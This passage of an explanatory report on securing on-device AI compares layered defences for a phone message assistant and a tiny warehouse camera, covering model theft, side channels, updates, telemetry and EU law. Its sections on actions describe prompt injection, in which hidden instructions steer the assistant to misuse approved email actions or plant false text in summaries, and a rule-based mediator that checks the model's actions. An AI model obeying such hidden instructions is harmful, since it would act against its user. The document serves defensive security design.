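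| Release | Tests of the quantised file, then a signed hash and version number | An altered or outdated model | A backdoor that the tests miss, or a stolen signing key | About 1.5 seconds to hash 1.5 GB, which a hash tree can spread out |
| Storage | Encryption, with a key sent only to phones that pass attestation | Someone copies the file | Reading the weights from memory | About 0.2 seconds to decrypt, and a server to run |
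| Inference | A secure area that shares the neural processor | Malware or the owner reads the weights and cached values | A flaw inside the secure area, or reading the memory chips | At least 1.5 GB of memory in use, and a first word 5% to 28% later |
| Actions | Ordinary code that checks each action | Prompt injection | False text in a summary, or a user who approves without reading | CapLite completed 28.1% of tasks instead of 59.4% |
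| Chat history | A separate key for each day, deleted after 30 days | A thief or investigator recovers old chats | Malware that reads chats while they are open | No memory of older conversations |
| Server requests | Encryption that only an attested server can undo | Staff or intruders read the request | A physical attack on the server, or a dishonest chip maker | A network connection and some delay |
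| After a theft | A watermark in the weights | Someone sells a copy | An imitation trained on ordinary answers | Up to 12.76% of accuracy with one tool |

These figures come from different models and devices, so adding them up wouldn't give their combined effect on any one phone. The accuracy figure comes from a test that protected one training example at a time. Protecting everything one customer wrote may lower accuracy further.

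The company should decide how to train the model first, because it can't add privacy to copies it has already released. Until phone manufacturers support running the model in a secure area, the company has to assume that a phone's owner with root access can copy the weights. Private training limits what a copy reveals about customers, and anyone can already download the model the company started from.

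The user's own messages remain exposed to malware with root access, even if the model runs in a secure area.

Summaries need no tools, so restricting the assistant's actions does not affect them. Replies require access to the user's email account. Microsoft recommends placing a mediator, a separate program that follows fixed rules, between the model and anything it can affect. When the model proposes an action, the mediator checks that the action is on an approved list, limits its details and frequency, and only then releases the password or token that the action needs. A hidden instruction can still lead the model to misuse an approved action, so Microsoft advises independent approval for anything serious or irreversible.

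### Do the layers multiply?

If three layers each fail in 10% of attacks, and they fail independently, all three fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attacks. This estimate is too low when one event can disable several layers. For example, if two of the layers fail only when the attacker has root access, which happens in 10% of attacks, those two always fail together. If the third still fails independently, all three fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks.

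Testing each layer separately wouldn't reveal the difference, because each still fails 10% of the time.

| Effect of root access | Attacks that get through all three layers |
|---|---|
| None: the layers fail independently | 0.1% |
| Causes half the failures of two layers | 0.5% |
| Causes all the failures of two layers | 1% |
| Causes all the failures of all three | 10% |

The result also depends on who is attacking. Someone who wants to steal the model can use their own phone and gain root access before starting. The two layers that depend on the operating system then always fail, and the remaining one fails 10% of the time.

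A defence that fails against only 0.1% of attackers still can't reliably protect a secret that is the same on every phone. If 1,000 people independently try to copy the model, each with a 0.1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 1% each, it is almost certain that someone will succeed. A user's messages are on only a few devices, so the risk to them depends mainly on the chance of a break-in on those devices. Layers therefore do more for the user's privacy than for the secrecy of the weights.

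Multiplying also makes sense only for layers that guard against the same threat. Someone who wants a customer's email from the training data has to get past the encryption, the secure area and then the private training. Someone who wants to put a false phone number in a summary may face no effective layer, because the action checks don't cover the content of summaries. A long list of controls can hide gaps like this, so the company should count the layers for each threat.

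### What the layers share

Three dependencies could each bring down several of the assistant's layers.

| If an attacker controls | These fail together | These still help |
|---|---|---|
| The phone's operating system | File encryption while the model runs outside a secure area, checks inside the app, open chats and the confirmation screen | Private training, and weights inside a secure area |
| The developer's signing keys | Model signatures, app updates, and any server check that trusts those signatures | Private training in versions already released, and secure boot |
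| The hardware maker's keys or designs | Secure boot, the secure area, attestation, the version counter and hardware-held encryption keys | Private training and limits on tools |

Private training survives all three because the company finishes it before the model reaches a phone. The others need some separation. The mediator, for example, is ordinary code that an attacker with root access can alter. Microsoft's design therefore protects the mediator and its credentials and includes them in attestation. On a phone, that could mean running the mediator in a protected virtual machine.

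The company can sign apps and models with different keys, keep the keys in separate hardware and require two employees to approve each signature. Someone who steals the model key could then sign a bad model but not a new app. Losing the app key is more dangerous, because an app signed with it could skip the model check and read the user's messages.

The hardware maker is the hardest dependency to avoid. In Google's data centres, Apple requires attestation from at least two vendors, but a phone usually has one main chip from one company. The assistant's maker can at least avoid storing the same master secret on every phone, so that breaking one phone's chip doesn't unlock the others.

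### Controls that get in each other's way

Encrypting a model also keeps out people who want to check it. The researchers who showed how to fool Android's photo filter could extract the model because the phone stored it unencrypted. Encryption would have slowed down both them and anyone interested in getting unwanted pictures past the filter. A company that encrypts its model could still give independent auditors the weights and publish the hash of the version they tested. Attestation could then confirm that a phone runs that version. Users would still depend on the auditors' competence and on the company's choice of auditors.

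Other conflicts have no neat solution. Moving more code into the secure area protects that code from the operating system but gives an attacker more to exploit there. Attestation can block users who run their own operating system, including people who installed it to get security updates the manufacturer no longer provides. Deleting chats promptly protects users but removes evidence of how an attack happened.

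### The microcontroller camera

A recent phone has roughly 10,000 times as much memory as the camera's chip. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip with 320 KB of working memory and 1 MB of storage. A model that recognises spoken keywords took 216 KB of the memory and 687 KB of the storage, leaving about 100 KB of memory and 310 KB of storage for all other software, including security.

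TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted internet connections, might not fit in that space. One widely used small version takes 45 to 300 KB of storage, depending on which features are included, and the networking software it needs takes another 40 KB, so the smallest configuration would fit and the largest wouldn't. TLS also needs a 16 KB buffer and tens of kilobytes of working memory for networking. Huckelberry and colleagues doubt that TLS can run alongside a model, based on code sizes, but they didn't test it.

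The camera can manage with lighter controls. AES, a standard cipher, takes under 1 KB of code and encrypts a short message in microseconds. A method for agreeing on keys takes just over 1 KB and runs in milliseconds. Several heavier controls are a poor fit. Continuously encrypting memory takes too much power, and repeating every calculation to catch induced faults would roughly double the energy for each picture. Masking, which combines each intermediate value with a random number so that power use doesn't reveal it, can take more than seven times the computation and eleven times the memory.

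A workable design looks like this:

| Stage | Control | Threat | What defeats it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Adversarial training, and private training if the pictures show real people | Altered images, or recovery of someone's picture | Larger changes to the image, or a weak privacy budget | Some accuracy, but no extra work on the device |
| Start-up | Secure boot and locked debugging ports | Someone reads or replaces the software | Induced faults, or memory that the locks don't cover | Very little |
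| Inference | Encrypted private layers, which only protected code can use | Malware or a thief copies the weights | Power measurements | 0.83 milliseconds per picture, and about 39 KB of protected memory |
| Calculation | Multiplications in random order | Power measurements reveal the weights | A very large number of measurements | Two extra lists as long as the widest layer |
| Results | A signed proof of which model gave the answer | Malware sends false answers | Physical faults, or a fooled model | 0.23 seconds per proof |
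| Messages | AES with a different key for each camera | Someone reads or forges messages | A key extracted from that camera | About 2 KB of code |
| Updates | Signed and encrypted updates | Someone installs a hostile model | A stolen signing key | About 55 KB of storage, including networking |

Even a small model can be too big for the secure area. Kiri and colleagues used a board with 64 KB of secure memory and a 76 KB image classifier. They encrypted only the last three layers and decrypted them in ordinary memory that the secure area had locked. The earlier layers stay readable, which could help a thief who has similar training data. Classifying a picture takes 1.16 seconds, and signing a proof adds about 20% to that. The requester can choose whether to ask for a proof, so the warehouse might ask for one only when the camera reports a person.

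The cheapest chips have weaker memory protection. According to Huckelberry and colleagues, some chips built around Arm's Cortex-M0+ can protect only 4 KB of storage from being overwritten, and in some cases can make only 512 bytes readable by the processor alone. A designer who wants to protect 39 KB of weights has to rule out those chips before choosing the model.

### When the attacker can take the device off the wall

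A thief can open a camera and connect instruments to its chip. Huckelberry and colleagues describe how Batina and colleagues recovered the structure and weights of small networks from the electromagnetic signals of two microcontrollers. The attack in *Guess My Weight* recovered a single weight from another small network, with 19 units, and the attacker had to know the network's structure in advance.

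Shuffling makes such measurements harder to use. If the chip multiplies its weights in a new random order for every picture, the attacker doesn't know which weight caused which change in power. But earlier shuffling software leaked the order through a division it used to pick each position. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) replaced the division with additions and subtractions on disguised numbers. Compared with the leaky version, this added 4% to the running time for a layer with 100 units and 0.49% for one with 1,000. The increase over software that doesn't shuffle is larger.

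An attacker can also copy a model without extracting its weights. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) sent 50,000 pictures to a microcontroller through its camera connection and recorded only the label the model gave each one. They used these labels to train a copy that agreed with the original 82% to 84% of the time, then used the copy to design altered pictures that would fool the original. Changing each colour value by at most 3% of its range cut the original's accuracy by 47.3 percentage points, from 85.3% to 38.0%. The best of the existing attacks they compared cut it by 19.7 points, even though that attack could see the model's confidence scores.

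The researchers warn that a sticker or printed pattern could fool every device running the same model. Their experiment altered digital pictures, which is easier than making a sticker that works from different angles and in different light. They also had pictures from the original training set.

A limit on queries would slow this attack. The design by Kiri and colleagues lets the model's owner set how many pictures a device will classify, and the secure area refuses any more. However, the limit has to allow for normal use. A camera that checks the door every ten seconds classifies 8,640 pictures a day, so an attacker who used its whole allowance would reach 50,000 pictures in under six days. The warehouse might notice that its camera had stopped working, but nobody would notice if the attacker had bought the camera.

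### Where the research is thin

The May 2026 review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues covers 61 experimental studies of AI on phones and smaller devices, 17 on attacks and 44 on defences. None of the defences dealt with altered inputs like these.

| Type of attack | Attack studies | Defence studies |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs that fool the model | 6 | 0 |
| Model theft | 4 | 27 |
| Side channels and other physical attacks | 2 | 3 |
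| Attacks on data privacy | 2 | 10 |
| Tampering | 2 | 3 |
| Draining the battery or processor | 1 | 0 |

The defence column adds up to 43, but the review gives a total of 44. Model theft accounts for 27 of the 44 defence studies, or 61%. This share appears as half in the review's abstract and as about two thirds in its conclusion.

The two zeros probably exaggerate the gap. The reviewers searched one database, Scopus, for peer-reviewed work up to December 2025. A study had to use one of five phrases, such as "on-device inference" or "TinyML", in its title, abstract or keywords, and also mention machine learning, deep learning or neural networks. The search could therefore miss a study that used "smartphones" or "compact models" instead of the five phrases, or one that used only the term "language model" instead of the broader terms. *Two is Better than One* (2025), for example, presents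 a defence for compact models. The search for defences also left out "adversarial" and "robustness". Leaving out "adversarial" probably mattered less, because the search for attacks included it and the reviewers screened both sets of results together.

Newer work has started to fill the gap. *AdvScan* (2026) proposes monitoring a device's power use while the model runs to detect altered inputs. Adversarial training also has a long history outside this field. But a defence tested on a large computer may need too much memory or energy for a camera, so the shortage of tests on real devices is still a problem.

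### Updates and stolen keys

The phone assistant can receive a new model every few weeks. The company can send it to 1% of phones first and watch for crashes before sending it to more. Each phone keeps the old model until the new one has started properly.

The camera may not have room for two versions of its software and model. If one version takes 687 KB, two need 1,374 KB, more than the 1 MB of storage, so a failed update could leave the camera useless. Replacing only the model is safer, since two copies of a 76 KB model take 152 KB. Huckelberry and colleagues' 2024 survey describes RIOT-ML, an operating system that can replace a model or even a single layer of one.

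The survey also describes Minerva, an update system that protects updates only with a checksum, a number that reveals accidental damage. Anyone who alters an update can calculate a new checksum, so an attacker who knows the format could install their own software. A signature prevents this. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) warns that attackers can intercept updates to devices they can physically reach, and that adding security hardware significantly raises cost and power use.

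Devices also need a way to stop trusting a stolen signing key. The maker can install two public keys at the factory: an everyday key for checking updates and a recovery key that can only approve a new everyday key. The maker keeps the private half of the recovery key offline. If the everyday signing key is stolen, the maker uses the recovery key to approve a replacement, then signs the current model again with the new key. Each device records the change in protected storage, so an attacker can't bring back the old key.

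An offline device won't receive the announcement. Microsoft notes that disconnected systems can't rely on live revocation. The phone assistant can use model keys that expire unless the phone renews them, but a camera that stopped working after a month without a connection might leave the warehouse unguarded. Its maker may prefer that the camera keep detecting people but refuse updates until it reconnects.

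### Monitoring without reading messages

The assistant's maker needs to know whether attacks are increasing, but it doesn't need to read anyone's messages. Each phone can report the model version, failed signature checks and the number of blocked actions. Even these reports can expose private information, because a blocked action suggests that someone targeted that user.

Randomised response is a simple way to hide individual answers. Suppose the company asks whether the assistant blocked a hidden instruction this week. Each phone secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads; otherwise it flips again and answers yes or no at random. A phone whose assistant blocked one reports yes 75% of the time, and any other phone reports yes 25% of the time, so a single answer reveals little about what happened on that phone.

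The total is still useful. If 2% of 100,000 phones blocked an instruction, about 26% would answer yes. The company subtracts the 25% it would expect without attacks and doubles the rest to get 2%. Random error would usually keep the estimate between 1.5% and 2.5%. With only 1,000 phones, the error would be about 5 percentage points either way, so the company couldn't reliably detect the problem. A small company may therefore do better with secure aggregation, which needs less noise.

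Asking the same phone repeatedly weakens the protection. One "yes" can triple the odds that a particular phone blocked something. If the true answer stays the same, four weekly "yes" reports can multiply the odds by 3⁴, or 81. The phone should therefore report rarely and store detailed records locally. After an attack, the user could choose to share a record of which model took which action and under which rules, without the messages.

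### After someone steals the model

The company can't recall a stolen copy, but it can limit the damage:

1. Confirm the theft by testing the suspected copy with watermark triggers that the company recorded before release.
2. Find out how the thief got the weights. A leaked key requires new keys, while a copy from memory suggests a flaw in the phone or a determined owner.
3. Repeat the privacy and altered-input tests, this time assuming that the attacker can read every weight.
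4. Fix the route the thief used before releasing another model, and stop renewing keys for phones that still have the flaw.
5. Retrain the model if attackers are using the copy to fool it, and test known attacks on the new version.

Encrypting the same weights again with a new key wouldn't help, because the thief no longer needs the encrypted file. If the company trained without privacy protection, it may also have to warn the people whose data it used.

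The defence should also cover what happens when an app is removed or a device is discarded. The phone assistant should delete its keys, chats and personal index when the user removes it. The camera's owner needs a simple way to erase its keys before throwing it away. If all the cameras shared one key, someone could buy a discarded camera and use its key to forge messages from any of the others.

### What European law requires

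The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most connected devices and software sold in the EU, so it would normally apply to both products. Its reporting duties have been in force since 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. For an exploited flaw, they must send a warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

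The Act counts a flaw as actively exploited only if someone has used it without the permission of the system's owner. Malware that reads other people's messages therefore triggers that duty, but an owner who copies the model from their own phone probably doesn't.

The remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. They will have to fix flaws for as long as they expect people to use the product, and generally for at least five years. A camera with a ten-year battery may need ten years of updates, so its maker has to leave room for them now. Products sold before that date are mostly exempt unless the maker substantially changes them. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that the reporting duties cover those older products, even after support ends.

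Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also requires makers of high-risk AI systems, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned data, poisoned models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. A message summariser would not normally count as high-risk. The camera might if it also stopped a machine when someone came too close, because it would then be a safety component. Its maker would then have to deal with altered images, and the May 2026 review found no studies of defences against these.

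The AI Act originally set these requirements to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so makers will need to check the current timetable. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk product that meets that Act's main security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, provided its declaration of conformity demonstrates the required level of protection.

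ETSI, a European standards body, published EN 304 223, a voluntary AI security standard, in January 2026. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to end of life and include supply-chain security, regular updates, monitoring and proper disposal of data and models. The camera's maker could use the standard as a checklist before the binding rules apply, but would still have to work out which controls fit in 310 KB.
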